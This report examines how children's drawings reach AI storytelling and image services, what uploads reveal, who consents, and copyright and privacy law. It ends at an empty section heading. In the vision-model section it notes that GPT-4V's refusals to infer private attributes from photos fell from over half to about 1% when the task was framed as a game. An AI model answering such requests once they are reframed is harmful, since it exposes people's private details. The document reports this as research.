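# Children's artwork and AI services: privacy, data use and legal protection

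## How children's drawings reach AI services

Several artificial intelligence (AI) services turn a photograph of a child's drawing into something new, such as an illustrated story, a moving cartoon or a lifelike picture. Parents, relatives, teachers and children themselves send in the drawings. One such service is Storybook, a feature of Google's AI assistant Gemini. In the company's announcement of 5 August, *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app*, Yawili (2025) described a tool that turns a short description into a ten-page illustrated book with narration. Yawili suggested using it to bring a child's artwork to life. The parent uploads an image of the drawing and adapts a ready-made prompt, or typed request, which begins "This is my kid's drawing. He's 7 years old" and asks for a creative storybook.

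A parent who follows that suggestion sends Google the drawing, the information that a seven-year-old boy made it, and the data that come with the parent's account and device. "Upload" here means all of these together. The parent is the account holder, while the boy doesn't have to be a user of any Google service. The protection his drawing gets may therefore depend on the account it passes through, on the child who made it, or on both, and American and European law tend to emphasize different factors.

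### What the services make from a drawing

Google still offers Storybook, and its product page, *Gemini Storybook*, lists drawings among the things users can add. Komando (2026) recommended the feature to parents in July 2026, in *This free tool turns your kid's pencil drawing into a 10-page storybook*. Users can ask for a funnier story or a watercolour style and get a new version with new pictures, then print the book or send relatives a public link to it.

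Other tools redraw the picture. OpenAI's *Creating images with ChatGPT* (2026) covers adapting existing images as well as making new ones from a description. In Tom's Guide's *This viral ChatGPT trick turned my kids' doodles into stunningly real images*, a parent describes photographing a drawing, uploading it to ChatGPT and asking for a realistic version that respects the details. Uploads from her phone kept going to an older image generator, so she emailed the photographs to herself and uploaded them from a computer. The drawing therefore passed through her phone, her email account and ChatGPT. In Tom's Guide's *I used Google's Nano Banana to transform my kids' artwork*, a parent did much the same with a Google image model, using prompts that called the picture a "child's drawing".

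Animation and video tools have largely merged. Meta's Animated Drawings, presented in *Using AI to Animate Children's Drawings* (2021), makes a drawn figure dance or jump. Gemini can turn any still image into an eight-second video with sound, and Google's *Turn your photos into videos in Gemini* suggests "bringing your drawings and paintings to life" as one use. Gonzalez's *3 ways to use photo-to-video in Gemini* starts with animating an illustration. Google Photos has a similar tool that works on images already in the user's gallery, so a parent who backed up a photo of a drawing months ago can animate it without uploading it again. The app's Create tab, which Google launched in the United States, also lets users restyle a picture and then turn the result into a video.

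Users can also ask questions about a picture and get text back. OpenAI's *Turn Classroom Images Into Study Materials*, a guide for schoolteachers, suggests photographing whiteboards, sticky notes and chart paper from group work so that ChatGPT can turn them into organised notes. A parent could similarly ask what a drawing shows or what the child might have meant by it.

### From the file to the result

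With all of these features, the app or browser sends the file over the internet to the company's servers, where the AI model runs. A digital picture is already a grid of numbers. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high holds a little over three million of them, three for the colour of each pixel. In a common design, software cuts the image into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers representing its contents. It also converts the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. The model combines these lists with its own internal numbers, often billions of them, in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is more numbers, which software turns into words, a picture or a video and sends back to the user.

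Processing a drawing does not change the model's internal numbers, so the model retains nothing of the drawing afterward, and the next family's request goes to the same model.

However, the company may retain the drawing, the prompt and the finished book in the user's chat history, with possible further copies in logs and backups. Some features need this storage. For example, a parent who returns the next day to ask for a different ending expects the service to have the earlier conversation. The retention period, meaning how long a company keeps an upload or a copy of it, varies with the company and the settings.

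Training is a separate operation. A developer runs the model on a large collection of examples, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. A drawing in the collection has a lasting, though usually tiny, effect on the model, and everyone who uses the model afterwards uses the altered version. Training on users' material normally happens some time after the upload, so it requires a stored copy. Until a company deletes every copy of a drawing, it can still decide to use the drawing for training, if its terms and the law allow.

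Secondary use is any use of an upload beyond giving the user the result they asked for. Training a model on a child's drawing is one example, and publishing the drawing in a dataset for researchers is another. A parent who wants a storybook made from the drawing has to let the company process it, but the company can make the book without training on the drawing.

Press coverage sometimes assumes that images uploaded to an AI service will be used for training. Wilkins (2026), in *Parents Are AI-Generating Pictures of Their Kids*, reported on parents who give ChatGPT phone snapshots of their children and ask for something that looks like a school portrait. Wilkins added that the images "will surely be used to train" the next generation of AI tools, but offered no evidence for that certainty. Whether images are used for training depends on the company's terms, the type of account and often a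 setting that the account holder can change.

### Four routes

A child's drawing can reach an AI service through an adult's account, a child's supervised account, a school account, or a public post or web page. The company running the service knows different things about the child in each case, and different rules apply.

Children's drawings ordinarily reach Storybook through an adult's account, because Google limits the feature to users over 18. The limit is odd for a product that an Android Authority reviewer called "clearly a feature designed to entertain and educate young children" in *Gemini storybooks let you be the star of your kids' bedtime stories* (2025). It stops children from operating the tool, but their drawings, names or ages can still reach Google, whose sample prompt includes an age. Unless Google has other information about the family, it can learn that a child is involved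 only from the picture or from what the adult types.

A supervised account is a child's account that a parent manages, such as a Google account under Family Link, Google's parental-control service. The company has the child's age on record before the child uploads any pictures. Storybook's age limit excludes these accounts, but a child can still upload a drawing to any other features that the company and the parent allow.

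Children do not always use AI services through their own accounts. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for its report *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Among AI users aged 9 to 12, 64% use AI on their own phone, tablet or computer, 47% on a school device and 37% on a shared family device. The survey asked about devices, not accounts, but a ten-year-old on the family tablet may well be using a parent's login, and the company's records will then show an adult. Some tools, including ChatGPT, also work without an account.

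The third route is an account that a school or district manages. Google (2025) made Storybook available in the education editions of Workspace, its software package for organisations. The over-18 rule applies there too, so in a primary school the person uploading a drawing to Storybook would be a member of staff. Edutopia, an education website, described teachers of pre-kindergarten and early elementary classes using Meta's tool with their pupils' drawings. With a school account, the school has an agreement with the supplier, and the parent may never deal with the company. A teacher who uploads the same drawing from a personal account is using the adult route, and the school's agreement does not cover that upload.

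Drawings also reach AI developers from the open web. A parent posts a drawing on social media, or a school puts an art display on its website, and a developer's software later copies the page along with millions of others. The family never asked for an AI result, so any use of the drawing in training is secondary use. The developer may have no account information about the family, only the drawing and any text around it.

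The polling company Ipsos B&A surveyed 1,028 parents in Ireland and 1,019 in France, all users of some online platform, for the two countries' data protection authorities (O'Leary and Marechal, 2026, *DPC & CNIL Sharenting Research*). In the previous year, 75% of the Irish parents and 71% of the French had shared photos, videos or information about their children online. Most kept the audience small. Only 8% of the Irish sharers and 7% of the French said that anyone could typically see what they posted, or roughly one in twenty of all parents surveyed. The survey did not ask about drawings. The nearest category was educational information, which included school projects, report cards and awards, and 27% of Irish sharers and 22% of French sharers had posted some.

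A picture can also move from one route to another. If a parent privately uploads a drawing to make a storybook and then shares the book by public link, anyone with the link can open it. Google allows public links for personal accounts but not for Workspace or Student accounts.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires companies to get a parent's permission before they collect personal information online from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at those children and to companies that know a particular user is under 13.

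The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about any identifiable living person, no matter who supplied it. A company needs a legal ground for each use of that data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest of the company that the person's rights do not outweigh.

COPPA covers personal information collected from children, so its application to a drawing can depend on who uploads it. When a seven-year-old uploads a picture to a children's app, the information plainly comes from a child. If the child's father uploads the same picture to a general-purpose assistant, the information comes from an adult, and COPPA may not apply. Under the GDPR, the father's role matters less, and the first question is whether the upload relates to an identifiable child.

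### How many families do this

No company or polling organisation appears to have published how many parents upload their children's pictures to AI services. The available figures measure closely related things.

*AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents by Lurie Children's Hospital, found that 81% had used AI to help with parenting. The most common uses were health information (53%), meal planning or grocery lists (49%) and advice on behaviour (43%). Planning activities and crafts came fifth at 37%. The reported uses did not include uploading pictures, which could mean that few parents do it or that parents were not asked about it. The accounts of parents using AI to redraw doodles or make school portraits come from social media posts and first-person articles, which show that some parents do these things but not how many.

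Children's own use is better documented. Common Sense Media found that 41% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI image or video generator, as had 36% of those aged 9 to 12. Of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI, 74% had made things such as images, videos or stories with it. Neither question distinguished pictures made from an uploaded drawing from those made from a typed description. The survey also left out children under nine, such as the seven-year-old in Google's sample prompt.

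Google counted more than 40 million videos made with its Veo 3 model in seven weeks across Gemini and Flow, its film-making tool, but did not report how many started from a drawing or how many of those drawings were by children. Meta has published the only large count specific to drawings. It said more than 3.2 million people visited its Animated Drawings site and uploaded 6.7 million images. This is good evidence that people will upload drawings in very large numbers when the result is fun, but weaker evidence about children, since Meta described the material as amateur drawings and adults could upload their own.

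## What a drawing and its upload reveal about a child

Suppose a seven-year-old called Maya draws her family in crayon. She writes her name on the drawing, and her teacher adds the school and the class. Her father lays the picture on the kitchen table, photographs it with his phone and uploads the photo to an AI assistant, asking for a story about "my daughter Maya, who is 7". The upload holds seven layers of information, but only the first three are on the paper.

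| Layer | Clues to who she is | Clues to what she is like |
|---|---|---|
| The marks | Few, unless the viewer already knows her drawings | Rough age, motor skill, who belongs to her family |
| Written words | Her name, school and class | Her language and school year |
| Handwriting | A possible match with other samples of her writing | How far she has got in learning to write |
| Background | An address on a letter, a face in a framed photo | The family's country, habits and perhaps income |
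| File metadata | The coordinates of the house, if the phone recorded them | Little beyond the date and time |
| Typed prompt | Any names her father types | Her exact age, and any worries he mentions |
| Account | Her father's name, email address and device | Earlier uploads and conversations about her |

A father might upload his daughter Maya's crayon drawing to an AI service to make a storybook. Identifying Maya means working out which child made the drawing, while inference means concluding something about her, for instance that she is clever, anxious or about seven. Either can happen without the other. The company may learn exactly who Maya is from her father's account and prompt, but learn almost nothing about her from the crayon figures. A stranger who opens the storybook through a public link may guess that a young child drew the original without knowing which child.

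Each layer therefore matters more to some people than to others. If Maya's father crops out her signature, the stranger loses the best clue, but the company still has his account. If the company de-identifies the picture by separating it from the account, a contractor who looks at it can still read "Maya" and the name of her school.

Phones can store a photograph's time and GPS coordinates in its file. Deleting that metadata doesn't change the picture itself, and *GeoCloak* (2026), a paper on hiding locations in images, points out that AI models can infer a location from visible clues alone.

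Clues from different uploads to the same account can also be combined. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes an AI agent investigating an invented social media user. One photo showed the name of a residential community, but several cities had a community with that name. A later photo showed a district name in small print and a notice about property-management fees. The agent used both photos to identify the community and infer that the user probably lived there. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole photo collections to infer details such as health conditions. A parent who uploads a drawing every week also builds a collection, though if the account is private, few people outside the company could see all of it.

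A child who draws her family also discloses information about other people, for example by labeling a baby brother and a grandmother in a hospital bed. That information may be wrong. An extra child at the edge of the page could be a cousin, a wished-for sister or a doll.

### A drawing compared with a photograph of a face

A photograph of a child's face identifies her far better than a crayon portrait does. Face recognition software converts the photographed face into a list of numbers and looks for close matches among other photographs. Someone with one picture of Maya and a large enough collection could find more pictures of her, perhaps with her name attached. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a system that edits revealing details out of photos. It sorts visual clues by severity and places a young girl's front-facing face in the top level, among unique identifiers.

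Abusers can also use image generators to put a real child's face from a photograph into a sexual image that looks like the child. Even edits that seem innocent worry some people in schools. Salaam (2026), in *What are the risks of AI photo apps?*, urged schools to warn parents about the safeguarding risks of using an AI app to remove the watermark from a school picture.

An image of a drawing carries neither of these dangers if it shows no real face. Maya's drawing does not record what she looks like, so nobody can use it to find her through face recognition or to make a sexualised fake that looks like her. If an image generator turns the portrait into a lifelike family scene, it has to invent the faces. Both dangers return if the image also shows Maya holding up the drawing, or a family photograph on the table beside it.

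However, software does not always distinguish drawn people from real people. In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) had three small open models judge whether each of 67 private attributes was present in 8,000 images. For several attributes, they then checked 50 images in which all three models had found the attribute and the human labeller had not. The models were right in only 18% of these cases for gender and 22% for hair colour, and drawings and statues were the most common causes of error. An automatic image-tagging system could therefore record the gender and hair colour of a figure in a child's drawing as those of a real person.

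### What psychologists have read into drawings

Psychologists have used pictures like Maya's to assess children for a century. In 1926 Florence Goodenough published the Draw-a-Man test, in which a child aged four to ten draws a man and the examiner gives points for details and correctly placed body parts. The test builds on a real pattern in how children's drawings change with age, described in *Drawing a Close to the Use of Human Figure Drawings* (Imuta, Scarf and colleagues, 2013). Children start at about four with "tadpole" figures, with one round shape for head and body. By the end of preschool they separate the body parts, and between seven and eleven they pay more attention to clothes and hair. Goodenough took the number of correct details as a sign of how far a child's concepts had developed, and so of intelligence.

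Psychologists later revised the test several times. Imuta and colleagues gave a recent version and a short form of a standard Wechsler intelligence test to 100 four- and five-year-olds in Dunedin, New Zealand. The drawing test scores a self-portrait on 23 features. Two people scoring the same drawings agreed almost perfectly, but the drawing scores correlated with the intelligence scores at only 0.27, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

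The drawing test classified individual children poorly. It put 36 of the 100 in the correct ability band out of five. It wrongly identified five children as having borderline intellectual functioning and missed the two whom the Wechsler test placed in that band. Fifteen of the 20 children it rated as superior were not. *Validity of the Draw a Person*, a study of another version, likewise found consistent scoring but little value as a screening test.

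Across large groups of children, drawings weakly predict later intelligence. In a British twin study, *Genes Influence Young Children's Human Figure Drawings*, parents asked four-year-olds to draw a girl or a boy, and scorers gave a point for each feature present in the correct number, such as two legs. The scores had a correlation of 0.20 with intelligence ten years later. Jensen, Sumanthiran and colleagues (2023) call this result remarkable in *Human perception and machine vision reveal rich latent structure*. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in intelligence, so a parent can learn almost nothing from the score about one child's later intelligence.

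The evidence that drawings can reveal abuse is weaker still. *Can Projective Drawings Detect if a Child Experienced Sexual or Physical Abuse?* (2012) reviewed the controlled research on whether signs such as genitals or missing body parts distinguish the drawings of abused children. Some studies had found such signs, but other researchers rarely replicated the findings, and mental illness was often another possible explanation. The review concluded that no sign or scoring system had enough evidence to support it. By then, some people had proposed that courts accept clinicians' interpretations of drawings as evidence.

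Researchers still use these tests. *Projective in Time*, a systematic review from 2025, includes a study of 34 Spanish children aged 5 to 11, all in the care of services for children at risk of neglect or maltreatment. The study found supposed signs of sexual abuse in most of the drawings, and the most common was an omitted or distorted body. Because all the children came from the same kind of service, the study cannot show how often these signs appear in other children's drawings. *A Method for Animating Children's Drawings of the Human Figure* (Smith, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the technology behind Meta's Animated Drawings, notes that ordinary children of four to six often leave out torsos, arms and hands.

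### Software that analyses drawings

Age is the most promising trait for software to estimate, because drawings change regularly as children grow. Jensen and colleagues used 255 drawings of people by 129 children aged eight or younger, and 50 drawings by 25 adults. They measured how similar the drawings were in two ways, using a neural network trained on photographs and the judgments of paid online workers, who also judged which drawings were better. The quality judgments combined with either similarity measure accounted for 69% of the variation in age (on a logarithmic scale). Including adults probably raised that figure, since it is easier to tell a toddler's drawing from an adult's than a six-year-old's from a seven-year-old's.

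The same methods predicted gender well. Given one drawing by a female participant and one by a male, the best model would correctly identify which was which about 87% of the time. But the test asks participants to draw a child of their own gender, so the model may have relied on long hair and triangular dresses in the drawings. Those cues would not indicate Maya's gender in her family portrait, which includes both sexes.

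A drawing app can record a child's speed and pauses as well as the lines and colours that a photograph of a crayon picture would show. In *Making drawings speak through mathematical metrics*, Sueur, Martinet and colleagues (2021) recorded 144 children aged three to ten and 41 adults as they drew with a finger on a tablet. Measures of line, colour and timing distinguished the children's scribbles from those of the adults.

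Emotion is much harder to infer from a drawing. Dan (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Affective State Recognition*, trained and tested three image classifiers on 1,472 children's drawings that psychologists had helped to label as happy, sad, angry, fearful or insecure. The best classifier matched the labels on 62.8% of the test drawings and the worst on 46.2%. Random guessing would score 20%, and always answering "happy", the most common label, would score higher than that. A more serious problem is that the labels record what experts thought the drawings expressed. Nobody measured how the children felt, so even a classifier with a perfect score would only reproduce the experts' opinions. Dan considers the best model suitable for PandaSays, an app meant to give carers insight into the feelings of autistic children.

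General-purpose AI models have not solved the problem either. *Reasoning Like Experts* (2025) reports that models handling both images and text struggle with fine detail and implied psychological meaning in the House-Tree-Person test, in which a therapist interprets a drawing of those three things. It also reports that therapists differ in their readings. Even on creativity, a less delicate subject, *Pencils to Pixels* (2025) found only moderate agreement (0.48, where 1 is perfect) between experts and automated scoring.

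*Can artificial intelligence achieve human-level performance?* (2020), a pilot study, trained a neural network to detect childhood sexual abuse from self-portraits. The network classified 72% of the test drawings correctly. It caught 79% of the abuse cases, and 80% of the drawings it flagged were abuse cases. Human experts' accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than the network's. That is better than one would expect from the 2012 review, and the result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

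Those last two figures depend heavily on whose drawings were in the test. Together with the overall accuracy, they imply that roughly seven in ten of the test drawings came from abuse victims and that the network wrongly flagged about 43% of the others. If a school ran it on drawings by 1,000 children, 50 of whom had suffered abuse, it would correctly flag about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 410 other children. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged children would have suffered abuse.

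Unreliable inferences from drawings can harm children and their families. A false alarm could put a family under investigation, and a false reassurance could leave a child with an abuser. A father who asks a chat assistant why his daughter Maya drew herself so small may get a fluent answer about low self-esteem when she simply ran out of paper. If the conversation stays in his account, the guess becomes part of what the company holds about her. Maya has no account there, so she may never learn of the guess or be able to correct it.

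### What vision models can read from the photograph

AI models that answer questions about images do much better with the objects around a drawing. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected photos from Reddit, mostly with no people in them, and asked seven models about the person who had posted each one. The questions covered age, sex, income, place of residence and four other attributes. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best of the seven, answered 77.6% correctly, and 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. In one example, it inferred from the appliances in a kitchen that the photo was from the United States, then picked out a document for a closer look and found that it was a Colorado tax filing.

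The test included only attributes that a human labeller had worked out from the same photo, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of kitchen photos reveal private details about a family. GPT-4V processed the whole collection in five minutes for $12, while the human labelling took about 40 hours. The model refused to answer more than half of the questions when the researchers asked directly, but only about 1% when they presented the task as a game.

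Newer models can often locate an outdoor photo fairly precisely. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 525 ordinary outdoor photos, with metadata removed and famous landmarks excluded. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre of the correct location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, at about 17 cents per photo. On a different set of images, Jin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro came within half a kilometre 40.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues found that broad features of a scene narrow down the region, while small, distinctive local details identify the exact place. A photo of a kitchen table has few such details unless it shows a window.

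Indoor clues tend to give a less precise location. *Plug to Place* (2025) infers only the country, from the shape of the electrical sockets. Its software was right 96% of the time when it found a socket, but only about a tenth of the hotel-room photographs it used showed one.

None of these evaluations used photographs of children's drawings, so what Maya's portrait reveals has to be inferred from their combined results. Her name and school are the easiest details to extract. A service that can read a photographed whiteboard can usually read words on a drawing too, although a seven-year-old's spelling and backward letters may cause some errors. The teacher's neat label would probably be the best clue for locating the family. Software could only roughly estimate Maya's age from the drawn figures, but her father has already typed it.

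## Who agrees to the upload on the child's behalf

When Maya's father uploads her family portrait, he accepts the AI company's terms of service, gives it a licence to use the drawing, and promises that he has the right to send the picture. The company's existing settings on secondary use also apply unless he changes them. Maya does not agree to any of this herself, and nobody has to ask her.

### What the account holder agrees to

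Under Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), whose current American version took effect on 30 July, people agree to the terms by using a Google service, even without signing in. Google then asks users to "make sure that you have the necessary rights" to whatever they upload. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are stricter, because users must "represent and warrant" that they have every permission needed, and they are answerable if that turns out to be false. Neither company's terms provide for checking whether users have these rights or permissions.

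A licence is permission to use something another person owns. Google doesn't claim ownership of the drawing, but its licence lets it copy and modify uploads to run its services, improve them and develop new ones. The licence lasts as long as intellectual property rights protect the content. American copyright in a drawing normally lasts for the artist's life plus 70 years, so if Maya lives to 85, a licence on a picture she drew at seven would last about 148 years. Meta's licence ends when Meta deletes the content from its systems, according to the July 2026 wording in ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. Until then, Meta can transfer the licence to another company.

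Google's licence covers only intellectual property and doesn't affect privacy rights. Permission to copy Maya's drawing therefore doesn't determine what Google may do with the facts about her in the upload.

OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the account holder opts out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists training generative models among the uses of saved chats and files while the Keep Activity setting is on. The account holder has to turn the setting off to stop this for future chats.

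Defaults like these have a large effect. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (*Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, 2002) asked people who had finished an online health survey whether the researchers could contact them about later surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to opt in, and about 96% when they had to tick a box to opt out. A parent who has left a training setting on may never have thought about it.

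Maya is not a party to her father's contract. Google's terms give legal rights only to the user and the company, so she probably couldn't sue under them if Google broke a promise to her father. But she may not be bound by the restrictions he accepted. In *B.F. v. Amazon*, children sued over recordings that Amazon's Alexa voice assistant had made of them at home, and Amazon tried to send the case to private arbitration because their parents had agreed to arbitrate. A federal appeals court refused in 2021 because the children had not signed anything. OpenAI's terms also contain an arbitration clause, and a child in Maya's position could make the same argument.

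### Parents, relatives, teachers and children

Parents have the best claim to decide for a child, but they don't necessarily consult the child. The American Bazaar's *Parents turn to ChatGPT for cheaper school portraits, raising privacy concerns* (2026) quotes Carlie Bond, a mother who made such portraits of her three children, and several strangers who commented on her TikTok post, but none of the children.

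In the United States, grandparents generally cannot consent for a child unless a parent or a court authorizes them to, but they can still open an account and upload a picture. In July 2026 WIRED reported on relatives who give children AI-generated storybooks in which the children are characters. One mother wrote on Reddit that she had forbidden her own mother to put family photos or identifying information into AI. The grandmother was making a birthday book anyway, using events from the girl's life, characters who resembled her and the family's first names. She may have thought that leaving out the photos was enough, but the names and events are uploaded too.

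The person uploading may never hear objections like this mother's. A father in Los Angeles told WIRED that his mother-in-law had given his two children four AI books, and that his wife didn't want to raise the matter with her. Another father asked for anonymity to avoid offending the people who had given his children the books. Imagitime, which sells such books, said it does not use customers' data for AI training. Even if that is true, parents may not know which company has their child's details until the book arrives.

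The News International's *Grandparents are turning kids' photos into AI art* (2026) described similar disputes. Relatives used the chatbot Grok to make pictures of one woman's toddlers on the Polar Express and sent them to her. Another woman had agreed with her mother on which family photos the grandmother could post, but the grandmother broke the agreement twice. Brandon, a 22-year-old, objected to an AI picture his mother made of him for fun, because he had never agreed to it. He is an adult, so his mother had no authority to agree for him, but the software still made the picture.

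These are anecdotes, and they concern photographs or descriptions of people, but a grandmother has no more authority to upload a grandchild's drawing from her fridge than to upload a photograph of the child.

When a teacher uploads a child's image, parents may learn of it only when the result comes home. Nikki Anderson, a mother in South Carolina, found an AI-generated picture in her six-year-old daughter's school bag in October 2026, according to Bored Panda's *Mom Furiously Calls Out School After They Create Unsettling Image*. It showed the girl as a nurse, and Anderson inferred that a teacher had uploaded a photo. Anderson was disgusted, but her daughter loved the picture, partly because it gave her the hair she had always wanted. Liking the picture doesn't mean the girl agreed to the upload, which she may not have known about.

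Under OpenAI's *Education Terms*, which cover ChatGPT for Teachers, the teacher personally warrants that she has all the necessary permissions. A teacher who uploads 25 pupils' drawings would be making that promise about every child, and she could hardly make it honestly unless she or the school had asked the families. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, business customers may not send personal information about children under 13. The consumer terms have no such ban, so a father can type his seven-year-old daughter's name and age into ChatGPT, but a storybook company that builds its product on OpenAI's models may not send OpenAI the same information.

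Meta tries to make sure that the person uploading photos to one of its AI features is also the person affected. Users who upload photos to improve AI images of themselves must promise that the photos show nobody else. The same rule could not work for a tool that turns children's drawings into storybooks for parents, because the tool is designed for parents to upload their children's work.

Children also upload pictures themselves. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and forbids account holders from letting anyone else use their accounts, so a father who lets his ten-year-old use his login breaks the terms. Google allows supervised accounts for younger children and holds the parent responsible for what the child does. Some of these uploads are also subject to COPPA's requirement for verifiable parental consent or the GDPR's minimum age for consenting to data processing.

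### Who owns the drawing

The child normally owns the copyright. In the United States, copyright in an original drawing belongs to its author from the moment it is on paper, whatever the author's age and without registration. British, French and German law also give copyright first to the person who created the work. The standard of originality is low enough that a crayon drawing of a family meets it, though a traced cartoon character probably would not.

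Under the US Copyright Act, a grandmother who is given a child's drawing owns the paper but not the right to copy the picture. Photographing and uploading it makes copies, so she needs the child's permission or an exception such as fair use.

American parents may not control the copyright in their child's drawing. Under California's Family Code, being a parent does not by itself give someone control over a child's property. Google and OpenAI both chose California law for their American terms, although the law of the family's own state may decide what a parent can do. Maya's father may therefore be wrong when he promises that he holds all the rights. He might rely on Maya's own permission, because American law lets a copyright owner grant a non-exclusive licence informally, even by conduct. If she hands him the drawing and asks for a story about it, she has arguably let him make one, but it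 is much harder to argue that she has also allowed the drawing to be used for AI training.

German parents are in a stronger position because they manage their child's property and so can license a drawing on the child's behalf. Parents who share custody normally act together. A German child under seven cannot make a contract at all, and an older child usually needs her parents' approval.

A child who accepts terms herself can sometimes disaffirm, or cancel, the contract. California lets minors do this with most contracts until a reasonable time after they turn 18. But a child who keeps the benefits of the contract may lose that right. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook*, young users objected to the company's use of their names and pictures in advertising. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2015, partly because they had kept using Facebook after suing it.

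*A.V. v. iParadigms* is closer to the case of a drawing. High-school students had to submit essays to Turnitin, a service that checks for plagiarism and archives the work it receives. Some wrote on their essays that they did not consent to the archiving. A federal trial judge in Virginia still held them to the terms they had clicked through. In 2009 an appeals court also ruled for the company, but because it found that the archiving was fair use. If a court took the same view of AI training, cancelling the licence would not help the child.

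A parent's consent can be harder to revoke than the child's own. In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), New York's highest court held that the actress Brooke Shields could not revoke her mother's consent to photographs taken when Shields was ten, because a state statute made that consent binding. The ruling applied New York's privacy law to a signed release, so it doesn't decide what happens to a drawing uploaded in California.

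In practice, a family would gain little by suing over one picture. The American Bazaar cites statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, but American copyright owners can generally claim them only if they registered the work before the infringement began, and few families register children's drawings.

### What parents understand and what children want

No published study appears to have tested whether parents know which AI settings allow training on their uploads. Research on terms of service suggests that many would not. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020), 543 university students signed up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms that included giving up a first-born child as payment. Parents uploading a child's picture have more at stake than these students and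 may read more carefully, but most probably don't read the full terms.

In a 2026 survey for the security-software company Norton, described in its *The Bots & The Bees*, 67% of American parents feared that AI could create fake images or conversations involving their child. Only 11% had never posted a photo of their child. The survey measured concern, and parents can be concerned without knowing anything about the settings. Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?* warns that parents may upload children's images to book generators without fully understanding who else will receive them, but this is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured how common it is.

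There is better evidence on what children want. *Parents' and Children's Preferences about Parents Sharing about Children on Social Media* (Moser, Chen and Schoenebeck, 2017) surveyed 331 pairs of parents and children aged 10 to 17. Parents and children broadly agreed on how much the parents shared, but the children thought parents should ask permission more often than the parents thought necessary. The children minded embarrassing material most and were comfortable with positive posts, so they might well accept a storybook made by a proud father. *Children Want Parents to Ask for Permission before "Sharenting"* (Sarkadi and colleagues, 2020) found a similar wish to be asked among a small group of Swedish children, some much younger.

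*The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer* (Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood, 2010) describes an experiment in which preschool children and adults borrowed modelling clay and shaped it into new objects. The children were more inclined than the adults to think that the clay now belonged to whoever had shaped it. A child of that age may feel strongly that her drawing is hers, but the experiment did not test views on copying, which leaves the original in place.

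### Permission and assent in research

Researchers who study children usually have to ask both the parent and the child. American federal rules for government-supported research require a parent's permission and the child's assent if she is capable of giving it. She must actively agree, because failing to object does not count as assent. An ethics board can waive the assent requirement, for example if the children are too young. In the European Union, doctors running a clinical trial must respect a refusal by a child who can form an opinion and assess the information.

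A child needs less competence to assent than to consent. Hein and colleagues (2014) interviewed 161 patients aged 6 to 18 about taking part in clinical research and compared their scores on a standard competence test with experts' judgments. Children under about nine and a half were unlikely to be competent to consent, while those over about eleven probably were. Maya, who is seven, would not pass, but she could still say whether she minds her father putting the drawing into a computer program, and whether the company may keep a copy to help build other programs.

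These research requirements don't bind a parent who uploads a child's drawing at home. They are more relevant to companies that use uploads to develop models, because those companies are using children's work for their own purposes. Meta asked for optional research consent on Animated Drawings, but only from the person uploading the drawing.

### Parental authority and the child's separate interest

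American constitutional law strongly favours parents. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), the Supreme Court sided with a mother who had limited her daughters' time with their grandparents, affirming a parent's fundamental right to make decisions about a child's care. Supporters of parental authority add that somebody has to decide, that a seven-year-old cannot assess a licence lasting longer than her life, and that parents already make far more serious choices about schools and surgery. A company required to ask Maya directly would also have to identify her, and so might collect more information about her than the drawing reveals.

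The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives the child rights of her own. Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views has the right to express them on matters affecting her, and adults must give those views weight according to her age and maturity. Article 16 protects her from arbitrary or unlawful interference with her privacy. In General Comment 25, from 2021, the UN committee that monitors the treaty applied these rights to digital life and listed parents' sharing of photographs online as a possible threat to children's privacy. Every EU country has ratified the convention, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it.

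France has partly written this into law. A 2024 law made clear that parents must protect their child's image rights together and involve the child according to her age and maturity. French children already had these rights, though Marie Claire described the law as giving them. The law concerns the child's likeness, so it would cover a photo of Maya holding her drawing but not the drawing alone. Marie Claire also reported that Italy was considering a similar bill.

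Defenders of parental authority can argue that Article 5 of the convention respects parents' role in guiding their children, and that Article 12 gives a child the right to be heard but not to veto the decision. They can also question the value of asking a seven-year-old who will say yes to please her father. Their opponents can reply that the father's interests differ from his daughter's. He enjoys the storybook and the relatives' compliments now, while she will live longest with whatever the company keeps. The risk to Maya is small if the upload contains only crayon figures, but greater if it includes her full name, her school and her father's worries about her.

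Parental authority is also a stronger justification for making the storybook than for training on the drawing. American courts presume that fit parents act in their children's interests, and a father who makes his daughter a book is plausibly doing so. Training on the drawing brings Maya no particular benefit, and if her father never looked at the setting, he hasn't made any judgement on her behalf. He can ask her about the story and turn training off without giving the company any more information about her.

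## Storage, human review and deletion after an upload

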